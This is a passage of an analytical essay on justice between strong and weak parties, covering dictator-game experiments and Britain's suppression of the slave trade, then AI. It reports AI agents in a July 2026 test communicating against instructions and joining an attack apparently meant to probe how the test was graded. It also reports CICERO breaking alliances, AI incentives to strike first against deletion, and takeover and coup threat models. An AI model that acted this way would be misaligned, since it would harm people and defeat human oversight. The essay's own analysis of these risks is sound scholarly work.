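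Bolton and Zwick had already tried a third game, the impunity game, in 1995. The recipient can refuse his share, but the proposer keeps his own anyway, so the recipient is in nearly the same position as Hume's creatures. The proposer chose between an equal split of $4 and an unequal one in his own favour. Over the last five of ten rounds, every game ended with the unequal split, compared with only 30 per cent in an ultimatum version with the same choices. Making the ultimatum version anonymous raised the figure only to 46 per cent, so removing the power to punish had a much larger effect than removing the observer.

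This result may still be compatible with compassion, because the unequal splits left the recipient between $0.20 and $1.80, and $1 on average. A proposer who chose the unequal split every time gave away a quarter of the money over the ten games, about as much as dictators usually give. Bolton and colleagues found in 1998 that dictators decide how much to give out of the total for the whole session, not game by game, and that dictators who give to several people make little effort to treat them equally. The proposers in the impunity game may therefore have felt that they had already been kind enough.

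A recipient who got 20 cents while another got $1.80 would be unlucky. The outcome resembles Hume's prediction of kindness without rights, because the giver decides when he has done enough and no recipient has a claim to an equal share.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money as well as give it. He gave every player $5 and each dictator another $5 to share or keep. In the standard game, 71 per cent of the dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, 35 per cent gave. When they could take up to $5, 10 per cent gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

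List suggests that people infer what others expect of them from the choices available. Giving nothing is the greediest choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks restrained when he could have taken $5. On this explanation, much of what dictators give in the standard game does not come from concern for the recipient, since that concern should not depend on whether taking is possible.

List's last treatment bears more directly on justice. Both players first earned their money by spending half an hour preparing a charity's mail. The dictators could again take up to $5. Of the 47 dictators, 66 per cent neither gave nor took, 6 per cent gave, and 28 per cent took. Nearly three quarters therefore left the recipient's money alone, as Hume's convention requires, although the recipients could not have stopped them and nobody would have punished them. The recipients were no more powerful than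 before, but the dictators seem to have regarded the money as belonging to the recipients.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, later pooled many experiments and reported that the option to take had no statistically significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed his data and found his study robust except on this point, where they disagreed with his coding and found that the option significantly reduced giving. Grech and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had used three different procedures under one name. In the standard procedure, half the subjects are dictators. In another, everyone gives and receives at once, and in a third, people choose before they know whether their choices will count. Grech and colleagues found that giving depended on the procedure. Averages over all three are therefore a poor guide to how people treat the powerless, because dictators know they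 are in charge only in the standard procedure.

Laboratory subjects also learned their norms among equals. They grew up with people who could refuse to help them, complain about them or hit back, and they returned to such people after the experiment. A dictator who leaves a stranger's $5 alone may be following a habit he formed in a world where taking things gets people into trouble. His restraint is still real, and it shows that the habit can outlast the vulnerability that may have produced it, at least for an hour or so. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the habit would last through twenty years of unchallenged power, or whether someone who had never needed other people would acquire it.

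### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better test of whether principle can restrain the strong for a long time and at great cost. When Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, Britain was the leading slave-trading power and seemed to have strong reasons to continue. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. The Africans on the ships had no way to punish Parliament for what was happening to them.

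Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Ships, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 per cent of income. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 per cent from the slave trade itself and 0.54 per cent from lost exports to its West Indian colonies. The total is rough, since the eight items they list add up to 1.95 per cent, but the breakdown shows that most of the cost was forbearance, in that Britain could have taken the model's *g* every year and did not.

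Kaufmann and Pape consider whether Britain gained in less obvious ways from suppressing the slave trade. Some abolitionists predicted that trade with Africa in other goods would grow, but it did not, and the naval bases in West Africa were far from the important sea routes. People were also aware of the cost. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports if it ended. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan examined Parliament's later votes on whether to stop the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main factor in support for continuing them.

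Compassion was not the only motive. Most Britons had thought slavery wrong since the middle of the eighteenth century but had done little about it. The people who acted were mainly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the nation. They therefore believed that *p* was not zero, because they could safely ignore the slaves' power but not God's, which Hobbes had called irresistible. This belief gave them a reason for restraint that had nothing to do with equality between Britons and Africans.

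Dissenters were also a small minority. The three largest groups made up about 3.5 per cent of English adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. They succeeded because the main parties were often closely matched and needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of deal a "saintly logroll", in which a party backs a moral cause to win over the people who care about it. The slaves got protection much as the children did in Lucretius's compact, because people with bargaining power chose to use it for them.

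Fear of the slaves may have played some part in the decision to free those already in the colonies. Slaves had overthrown their masters in Haiti after a revolt that began in 1791, and a large revolt broke out in Jamaica in 1831, two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. Because the enslaved had some power to resist, emancipation is a less clear example of restraint towards the powerless than the ban on the slave trade. Parliament also voted £20 million in compensation to the slave-owners.

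Britain was less restrained towards Portugal and Brazil. It began searching their ships without their agreement, Portugal's in 1839 and Brazil's in 1845. But in 1845, after an outcry in France, it suspended an agreement that had let its navy search French ships. France was a major naval power and a possible enemy in a future war. Britain pursued slavers on principle, but how far it went depended partly on the strength of each country's navy.

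There was also a limit to what British consumers would pay. From 1835 to 1846, duties that favoured sugar from free labour cost them at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, which made it easier for slave-grown sugar to compete, but it kept the patrols and in 1850 defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron.

Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was extreme, and they know of no other that clearly matches it. It is enough to refute the claim that a powerful state will never make large sacrifices for people who cannot resist it, but it is much weaker evidence that powerful states can be expected to make them. They calculate that development aid from rich countries, excluding aid with commercial strings attached, averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996, about an eighth of the share they think Britain gave up.

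## Would advanced AI end the rough equality of power?

Athens, the American slave-owners and the British Parliament were all far stronger than the people in their power. But they were human beings or groups of them, who had to sleep, could die of a knife wound and relied on other people's help. An artificial intelligence might have none of these weaknesses, so advanced AI is the first thing on earth that could plausibly have the irresistible power Hobbes ascribed to God.

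Rough equality could also end even if people stay in control of AI. A small group might use obedient AI systems to overpower everyone else, or governments and companies might gradually stop needing most of the population without anyone planning it.

### What would have to be false

The equality premise rests on several facts about human beings, and an AI system might differ from us in some of them but not in others. Earlier writers relied on five:

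1. Enemies can destroy anyone, by stealth or by combining. This would be false of a system with so many copies that nobody could find and delete them all.
2. Everyone has to rest. This would be false of a system that ran day and night, or whose copies took turns.
3. Everyone needs other people's cooperation. This would be false of a system that could get electricity, repairs and weapons without willing human help, and of a ruler who owned one.
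4. Nobody's mind is far beyond the rest. This would be false of a system whose plans people could neither understand nor anticipate.
5. The weak can out-combine the strong. This would be false if a strong party could multiply, or break up alliances against it, faster than people could form them.

A system could break some of these conditions and still be weak. A brilliant program that never sleeps is little threat if it runs on one computer that anybody can unplug. People's ability to combine against a stronger party matters most, because the collective version of the premise depends on it. The other conditions mainly affect how hard it is for them to win once they combine.

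### Copies, sleep and secret attacks

An AI model is a large file of numbers that people can copy. Suppose that people hunting for a dangerous system have a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy. If there are twenty copies, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But if there is also a 30 per cent chance that a shared flaw, or a single order to the companies that own the computers, would disable every copy at once, the overall chance rises to about 39 per cent and stays above 30 per cent however many copies there are.

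Companies run their most capable models in data centres, where they can switch them off. They cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, once other people have copied it. But copying alone does not make such a model powerful, because someone must still supply a computer to run it.

Hart's strongest man loses his advantage whenever he sleeps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems work without fatigue. Computers break down, but if each of ten is down a third of the time, and the breakdowns are unrelated, all ten will be down together only about 1/59,000 of the time. Human guards can also take shifts, but the strong man has to keep on good terms with them. An AI system that used its own copies as guards might not have to, provided the copies really shared its aims.

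Hobbes thought the weakest could kill the strongest partly because they could use stealth. AI may make stealth a weapon of the strong as well. The clearest recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose tests of AI models include simulated attacks on computer networks. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a much better defended network, into which AISI had not deliberately built a route. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer model succeeded in all twelve of its runs and the other in all eleven that it finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

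Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack: AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders were responding, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

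Even a much stronger result would be little evidence of whether people could stop such a system, since a dangerous attacker may still be easy to switch off. One of the runs in AISI's test ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

Haigh also expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, because AISI finds that such models lag the leading ones by four to six months. This might make human beings more nearly equal in Hobbes's pairwise sense, since more of them could seriously harm people more powerful than themselves. It would not necessarily make anyone safer, any more than giving every state atomic weapons would.

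### Minds that pull apart

Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, predicted in 2011 that AI would end the rough equality of human intelligence. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, he argues that people today are about equally intelligent, since they share the same everyday skills and can learn each other's languages. He expects this to change once people can buy intelligence, either by enhancing their own brains or by owning machines that think for them. The rich would buy more intelligence and use it to get richer. Eventually, he predicts, the most intelligent will speak languages that others can never learn, which will shut most people out of decisions about their own society.

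Whether the gap grows depends on how much a better mind helps in getting a still better one. Suppose one person starts with a mind 10 per cent better than another's, a ratio of 1.1, and each round of spending raises the ratio to the power 1.5. After ten rounds the better mind is about 240 times as good. If each round instead takes the square root of the ratio, because improvements get harder to find, the gap almost disappears. In both cases people can use wealth to buy intelligence and intelligence to earn more wealth, so this feedback loop alone does not show that the gap will grow. Hibbard assumes the first case, and he may be right.

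Hobbes expected people's mental abilities to stay roughly equal because equal time gives people equal experience. An AI system that ran a thousand copies of itself and could pool what they learned would gain nearly three years of experience every day.

Some evidence suggests that AI is now improving faster. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay that an OpenAI employee published in November 2026, the non-profit METR studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. It found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public report, and that its spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities. If that spending explains the speed-up, then the speed-up is not evidence that AI is improving itself.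 Faster progress on well-specified tasks also does not amount to a mind whose plans people cannot understand.

### Who can combine faster

To act together, people have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out, which is why twenty slave-owners could rule eighty slaves. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions, may be able to do this more easily. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during an OpenAI test in which they were supposed to work in isolation, and that about 700 joined in an attack on another company.

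The episode shows that AI agents can already combine in large numbers without a person organising them. It is weaker evidence that they could form a lasting confederacy. The agents were all taking the same kind of test, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the attack as an attempt to find out how the test was grading them. An alliance against humans would have to last much longer, and its members would have to keep cooperating after people started shutting them down.

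Still, copies of one model might cooperate with fewer promises and precautions than human allies need. Because they have had the same training, each can expect the others to respond to a situation much as it would. But this similarity could also make them all fall for the same trick.

Copying AI could also let a rich person or company buy the advantage of numbers, which the weak have usually had. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a run by the newer model in AISI's test as $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs, if there were enough computers. To match that, other people would need money and computers as well as allies.

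Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a cleverer swarm of such agents could seize much of the internet within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. The warning is hard to dismiss as advertising, because Amodei knows the technology well and was arguing for his own industry to slow down. But it is still a forecast about systems that do not yet exist.

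### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their power even if no AI system attacked anyone. In their view, governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, do its work and fight its wars. Even a dictatorship has to recruit people for its security forces, and those recruits can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If AI systems could do these jobs, voting and protest might continue, but rulers would have less reason to respond to them.

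Suppose a government would gain 40 a year by taking away its citizens' rights, but would lose 60 in taxes, work and military service because people would no longer cooperate willingly. The government is better off respecting their rights. If machines can replace 50 of that 60, the loss falls to 10, and the government comes out 30 ahead by taking the rights away, even though the citizens are as strong and clever as before and just as angry about losing their rights.

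Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the result is inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

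Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, having the state tax the profits of AI and share them out, could make matters worse in one respect. Taxpayers have leverage over a government that needs their money, whereas the state has leverage over people who live on its payments. The position of those people could come to resemble that of Hume's creatures.

Competition could bring about this outcome without anyone intending it. A company that refuses to replace its staff may lose business to one that does, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fall behind a rival that uses machines. In the milder of two cases that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide how society uses its resources. In the worse case, they cannot afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

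A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. The objection is fair, because people who saw their jobs and influence disappearing might interrupt that progress, and early on they would still have the votes and labour to do it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that each company and country would fear being the only one to stop. The argument then depends on whether people notice early enough and can coordinate, the same uncertainty that applied to the crowd in the *Anonymus Iamblichi*.

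So far the displacement is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American national income had stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. They argue more convincingly about why this dependence on labour matters than about how soon it will end.

### Rulers without helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes a quicker and more deliberate way that AI could end the rough equality of power. So far, anyone seizing a country has needed many helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. Advanced AI could make those helpers unnecessary. A head of state might replace them with systems loyal to him personally. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody, and those systems might pass it on to later systems they help to design.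 Or a few people, perhaps at a single company, might keep for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or developing weapons.

The inequality in this argument is between human beings. A machine army would let one person dominate others "without co-operation", which Hart thought impossible for more than a short period. The argument does not depend on AI systems being stronger than their owners or having aims of their own.

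Suppose that a ruler's unlawful order has to pass through ten commanders, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The order gets through with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI model replace all ten commanders, and the model also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing but the copies all respond alike, the order gets through 80 per cent of the time. But a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them at every post, and the ruler could not simply look for a more willing commander. Whether AI makes a coup easier therefore depends a good deal on who decides how the model responds.

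The ruler would still be vulnerable while he slept, and a cook could poison him. If he had carried out the coup with nine others, the ten might remain roughly equal in power. Each would then have a reason to keep his promises to the others, as slave-owners often did to one another, but also a reason to get sole control of the machines before somebody else did.

Hibbard had already worried about this in 2011. He expected wide political support for designing AI so that it could not take control of all humans, but thought politics would favour teaming AI with the rich and powerful. He considered this the greatest danger, because it would combine superior intelligence with a human nature that power corrupts. People who hoped to use AI to seize power might also support a rule against AI seizing it on its own.

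Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and no army today could do without its soldiers. The argument is about what would happen if an army could.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

The most developed case against expecting a sudden loss of equality is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent, and compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools.

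Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can do far more to their surroundings than their ancient ancestors could because of better knowledge and technology, though human brains have hardly changed. On this view, intelligence alone does not make an AI system powerful, because the system also needs equipment and access to the places where it would act. People decide whether to provide these, and they can limit the system's permissions, watch what it does and use other AI systems to strengthen their defences.

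Narayanan and Kapoor also expect large effects to come slowly. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates their three stages with an example. Building a better language model is invention, and using it to make a good legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion comes when many law firms adopt the tool, which requires them to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the progress in generative AI has been in invention. An AI that scores highly on a test such as AISI's is therefore still far from controlling an economy or an army.

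This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from a model's test results that it could overpower humanity, but it is less reassuring about coups. If power comes from tools and access, then a ruler who controls all the tools and access may dominate everyone else, even if the AI only does what he tells it to.

The essay's thesis is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and *should* keep under control, and even people who expect the worst could agree that they should. *Iron Makes Iron* says that fear of self-improving AI has become exaggerated, but also that letting AI direct the development of its successors with little or no human oversight would be a bad idea. That advice would be unnecessary if human control were certain to continue.

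Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection seems right, since gradual change can still lead to something new, and Kulveit and colleagues predict gradual change. Speed still matters because the weak need time to notice what is happening and join forces.

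Surveys of experts give the slow view only a little support. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that answers 69 years apart suggest the experts had no settled view. They also answered before the results of 2026.

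The best physical reason to expect equality to last is that AI systems need things that people provide. A data centre uses a great deal of electricity, and its chips wear out. People build the power stations, mine the metals and run the factories that make new chips. Anyone who relied on an AI system to rule the world would have to keep all of this going, and so would an AI system that ruled by itself.

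But people can be needed and still have no power, as was true of slaves. The workers at a power station could stop a hostile system only if they knew what it was doing, could agree to act together, and could not be coerced or replaced. At present, replacing workers across the whole supply chain would be hard, and their employers mostly cannot coerce them. If robots took over the mining and repairs, the workers would lose that leverage, even if the change took fifty years.

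## What could bind an agent far stronger than humans?

Suppose someone builds an AI system that no combination of people could resist and that needs nothing from them. In the earlier payoff model, *p* and *c* are both zero, so the system gains by taking anything it has any use for. Such a system may never exist, but the case excludes every reason for restraint that rests on human strength or usefulness, leaving only the reasons a theory of justice can include without relying on either.

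### What each theory implies

The philosophers in this table were not writing about machines. The middle column gives what each says, and the right-hand column gives an inference from it.

| | What he states | What seems to follow for humans and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A man with irresistible power would have no reason to give up his right to everything. People's weakness obliges them to obey God. | The agent has no reason to make a covenant and does people no injustice. They may owe it obedience. |
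| Hume | Masters owe powerless rational creatures gentle treatment but no justice. | Humans are now the creatures, and have no rights against the agent. |
| Hart | The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could make. | Humans have nothing to bargain with, so the best terms may be terrible. |
| Gauthier | A party that gains most by coercing others has no reason to refrain. | Humans fall outside the bargain, as animals do now. |
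| Rawls | Anyone who can give justice has a claim to it. | The agent owes humans justice, but has no selfish reason to provide it. |
| Goodin | The more power you have over someone's interests, the more you owe them. | The agent owes humans a great deal, and again may not care. |

The inference about obedience is the weakest. For Hobbes, a captive in chains owes his captor nothing until he promises to obey. An agent that needed nothing from people would have no use for their promises, so people might never owe it anything. Hobbes also thinks nobody can give up the right to resist a killer. On his account, if the agent tried to exterminate people and they fought back, neither side would be acting unjustly.

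In Hume's example, compassion is the only motive that protects the creatures from their masters. He could assume that the masters felt some compassion because they are human. An agent without compassion would have no such motive to be gentle, and it is unclear whether Hume could say that it had a duty to be, since he traces moral duties to feelings that human beings share.

Rawls's verdict assumes that the agent is capable of justice. If it were not, calling it unjust might be like calling a flood unjust, though the people who built and released it would still have wronged everyone else.

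### Would intelligence be enough?

An agent might respect people simply because it was intelligent enough to see that it should. Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, ask what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other. They draw on Risse's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which sets out how several philosophers might answer.

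Hume thought reason does not settle what anyone should want. If he was right, a superintelligence could have any goal, including filling the universe with paperclips, and its intelligence would only make it better at pursuing that goal.

Immanuel Kant thought that morality follows from rationality. As Risse presents the argument, things have value only because rational beings choose them, so an agent that values anything must value its own capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, and an agent that mistreats them therefore contradicts itself. If this argument is sound, a superintelligence might behave better than people do.

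The doubtful step is from valuing one's own capacity to choose to valuing everyone's. A man can value his own eyesight and care nothing for a stranger's without contradicting himself. Kant's defenders reply that the capacity to choose is different because it gives everything else its value. Risse notes that many very able philosophers have rejected Kant's position, and he leaves the question open. Even a sound proof would not be enough unless the agent was also built to act on what it had proved.

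Risse finds a more modest hope in the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work on appropriate ways of responding to things of value. A superintelligence might notice that human minds are remarkable and treat them accordingly. But Risse points out that animals have remarkable capacities too, and humans have mostly used animals as they pleased. He hopes that a superintelligence would do better, but admits that we cannot know.

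### Trade and legal rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. The paper defends these rights as a way to protect humans, whether or not AI systems can suffer.

They begin with current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A system strong enough to resist would have a reason to strike first, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to strike before it did. Hobbes called this kind of preemption "anticipation."

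For now, AI systems are weaker than humans, since their owners can switch them off at will. The scope claim would therefore exclude them from justice too, even if they turned out to be capable of treating others justly.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. If they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have had in peace.

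A peace treaty would not solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple promise never to delete AI systems would work. If people made that promise but still put the systems to work for human ends, the systems would have to get more than 1,000 or they would fight, and people would have to keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave the systems alone. Both conditions can hold when a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not when it yields only 3,999. People would also be tempted to break the promise later, since they would have to give something up to keep it.

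Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a contract of this size because breaking it would not destroy the courts. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. A side that expects an attack should still attack first, but Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here by giving each side grounds to expect peace.

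They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But at some discount rates, no number of exchanges is enough. With a discount factor *d* from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.999 that is 3,000, which is less than the value of attack. Trade is worth more only if *d* exceeds 0.9994. This might not matter much in practice, because if the parties made millions of exchanges a year, *d* would be very close to 1.

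More seriously, the model gives the winner of a war a fixed sum, as though it would produce nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that the agent could use what it had seized to produce 2 in every later round. Trade would then take 5,000 rounds to overtake attack. If the agent could produce 3 a round by itself, trade would never overtake attack.

Salib and Goldstein answer that even an agent better than people at everything may gain by hiring them. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in fees. This is comparative advantage, the standard explanation of why rich countries trade with poor ones. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its machines and save its chips for work it valued more.

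A lawyer who gains by hiring an accountant cannot simply take the accountant's house instead. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain by trading if each keeps what it has, but not that the stronger gains by letting the weaker keep it. Suppose a man's work is worth 5 a day to the agent, but the land and energy that keep him alive would be worth 8 a day if the agent used them itself. The agent would do better without him, even though his work is useful. Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They point out that a more capable system might relieve the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. It might equally invent robots that reduced the value of the man's work to 1 a day.

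People who doubt that trade would protect us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace replied in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that ants could do plenty of useful jobs for us, and that the main obstacle is that we can't talk to them. An AI system could talk to us. Hobbes similarly said that nobody can make a covenant with beasts because they don't understand our speech. Grace's reply is a good answer to the claim that the weak have nothing to sell, but it gives less reason to think that trade would protect them. A builder who could talk to ants nesting on his site might offer them work, but if the plot was worth more to him than anything they could do, he might only warn them before building on it.

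Salib and Goldstein mean their proposal for systems of moderate power, which could do people great harm but would run real risks in a war. They do not claim it would restrain an agent that nobody could resist. If the first systems we considered giving rights to were much stronger than moderate, they write, "We are dead either way." They also see that a moderate system might use its earnings to become irresistible, so they would make its rights conditional on not building up its ability to harm people, and would not give it a right to copy itself or improve its own abilities. These restrictions are meant to preserve a rough balance of power, so the proposal depends on that balance and cannot replace it.

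The evidence they cite has the same limit, because it comes from groups that could hurt each other. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

### Several systems that check one another

States already restrain powerful officials by dividing power and letting other bodies review what they do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether this could also restrain a superintelligent system with a limited public job, such as checking that countries are keeping a treaty. He concludes that even if the system tried to do its job, the arrangement would fail four of his six tests for structural reasons. People could not follow the system's reasoning or effectively contest its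 decisions. They would struggle to stop its job from growing, since it would do almost everything better than they could. And if it failed, nothing else could take over.

Rost compares this with a central bank. Legislators may not follow a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually replace him. When one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligent system, Rost argues, every check depends on the same human ability to judge how well the system is doing, so all the checks fail if people lack that ability.

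Rost suggests that several systems with different aims might check one another, but does not develop the idea. Risse similarly applies Hobbes to machines, imagining that several superintelligences might fear one another as people do in the natural condition and set up a shared authority for the same reasons. He adds that it is unclear whether humans would benefit.

There is good reason to doubt that rivalry among several powerful systems would protect humans. Suppose that three systems each have a strength of 100 and all humans together have a strength of 10. Each system has reason to restrain itself towards the other two, but none has reason to fear the humans. If one system seized everything people owned, the other two might object that it was becoming too strong, but the three could avoid this conflict by dividing the property among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European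 states agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid conflict with one another, and no Africans took part.

Humans would be safer if the stronger agents were closely matched and could not agree. If two systems opposed to each other each had a strength of 100, people with a strength of 10 could decide which one won, much as the Dissenters could hold the balance between Britain's main parties. But if one system grew to 130, human support would no longer matter to either.

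The systems might also never be rivals. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of one system that have identical goals and can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker. Agents with a common task can also combine, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack. Anyone who wanted to divide power among AI systems would have to give them different aims and find a way to confirm that the aims differed.

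People would also have to decide which system to believe when two systems accused each other. They may have some chance of judging correctly, because it is often easier to check a claimed mistake than to find one. A reader who could never have proved a theorem may still understand an error in a proof once someone points to the line. But understanding an accusation would not give people the power to act on it. They would still need at least one strong system to take their side, and if no system needed their help, this would depend on what that system cared about.

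### Promises made early

While AI systems still depend on people, the two sides might settle terms that would hold after the balance of power had shifted.

If neither side knew which would end up stronger, both could have a reason to agree on how to divide resources. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, each side has an even chance of being the stronger, and an amount *x* is worth √*x* to whoever has it. Without an agreement, the winner takes everything, so each side can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under an agreement that gives the winner 81 and the loser 16, with 3 lost in running it, each can expect 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, so both should sign. But once the winner knows it has won, it would gain by breaking the agreement.

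Hobbes argued that covenants without the sword are only words, and here the party that might break the agreement has gained the power to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein add that the side that expects to lose ground has a reason to attack while it still can, as Hobbes's healthy man has a reason to restrain the sick man before the sick man recovers. People who trusted the agreement might therefore be safer if they kept the means to enforce it for as long as possible, but doing so could give the AI system a reason to doubt them.

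The United States made an agreement of this kind in 1868, when fighting had gone badly for its army. The Treaty of Fort Laramie set aside the Black Hills for the Lakotas. Miners later found gold there, and in 1877 the government took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of over $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. The treaty did not stop the government from taking the land, but it still had some force in American courts because the country had laws and judges that gave weight to treaties, and an AI system might have nothing similar.

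Some AI systems have already used promises as tactics. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. CICERO persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then broke them. This shows that a system can be good at winning trust without any lasting commitment to deserving it, though it doesn't prove bad character, since breaking alliances is part of the game.

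People could try to ensure that the stronger agent would lose something by breaking the agreement. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a device that would destroy whatever the AI system valued if it took over. Such a device might restrain a moderately powerful system, but a system too powerful for humans to resist could presumably disable the device before taking over. Everyone would also have to live near the device in the meantime.

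The agent might also be bound by the prospect of someday being the weaker party. The Melians made this argument to Athens, but the Athenians decided to take the risk. A powerful AI system might expect to build a still more powerful successor, or to meet a stronger rival, and so might want to establish that the strong keep their promises to the weak. This would give it a reason to keep its own promises only if the successor or rival was likely to care about the precedent.

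### A sense of justice that does not depend on power

People could instead try to build an agent that wants to treat them justly whether or not they can help or harm it. That would mean giving it what Rawls calls a sense of justice. Of the four proposals, only this one would still work if the agent's power had no limit.

The designers of an agent far stronger than humans would first have to decide what justice requires. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) applies Rawls's principles to the AI systems that courts, lenders and welfare offices already use. He argues that the use of these systems must be justifiable to citizens who disagree about how to live, respect those citizens' basic liberties, and work to the advantage of the worst off. He is writing about institutions that people still run, but designers could give a more powerful system the same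 principles.

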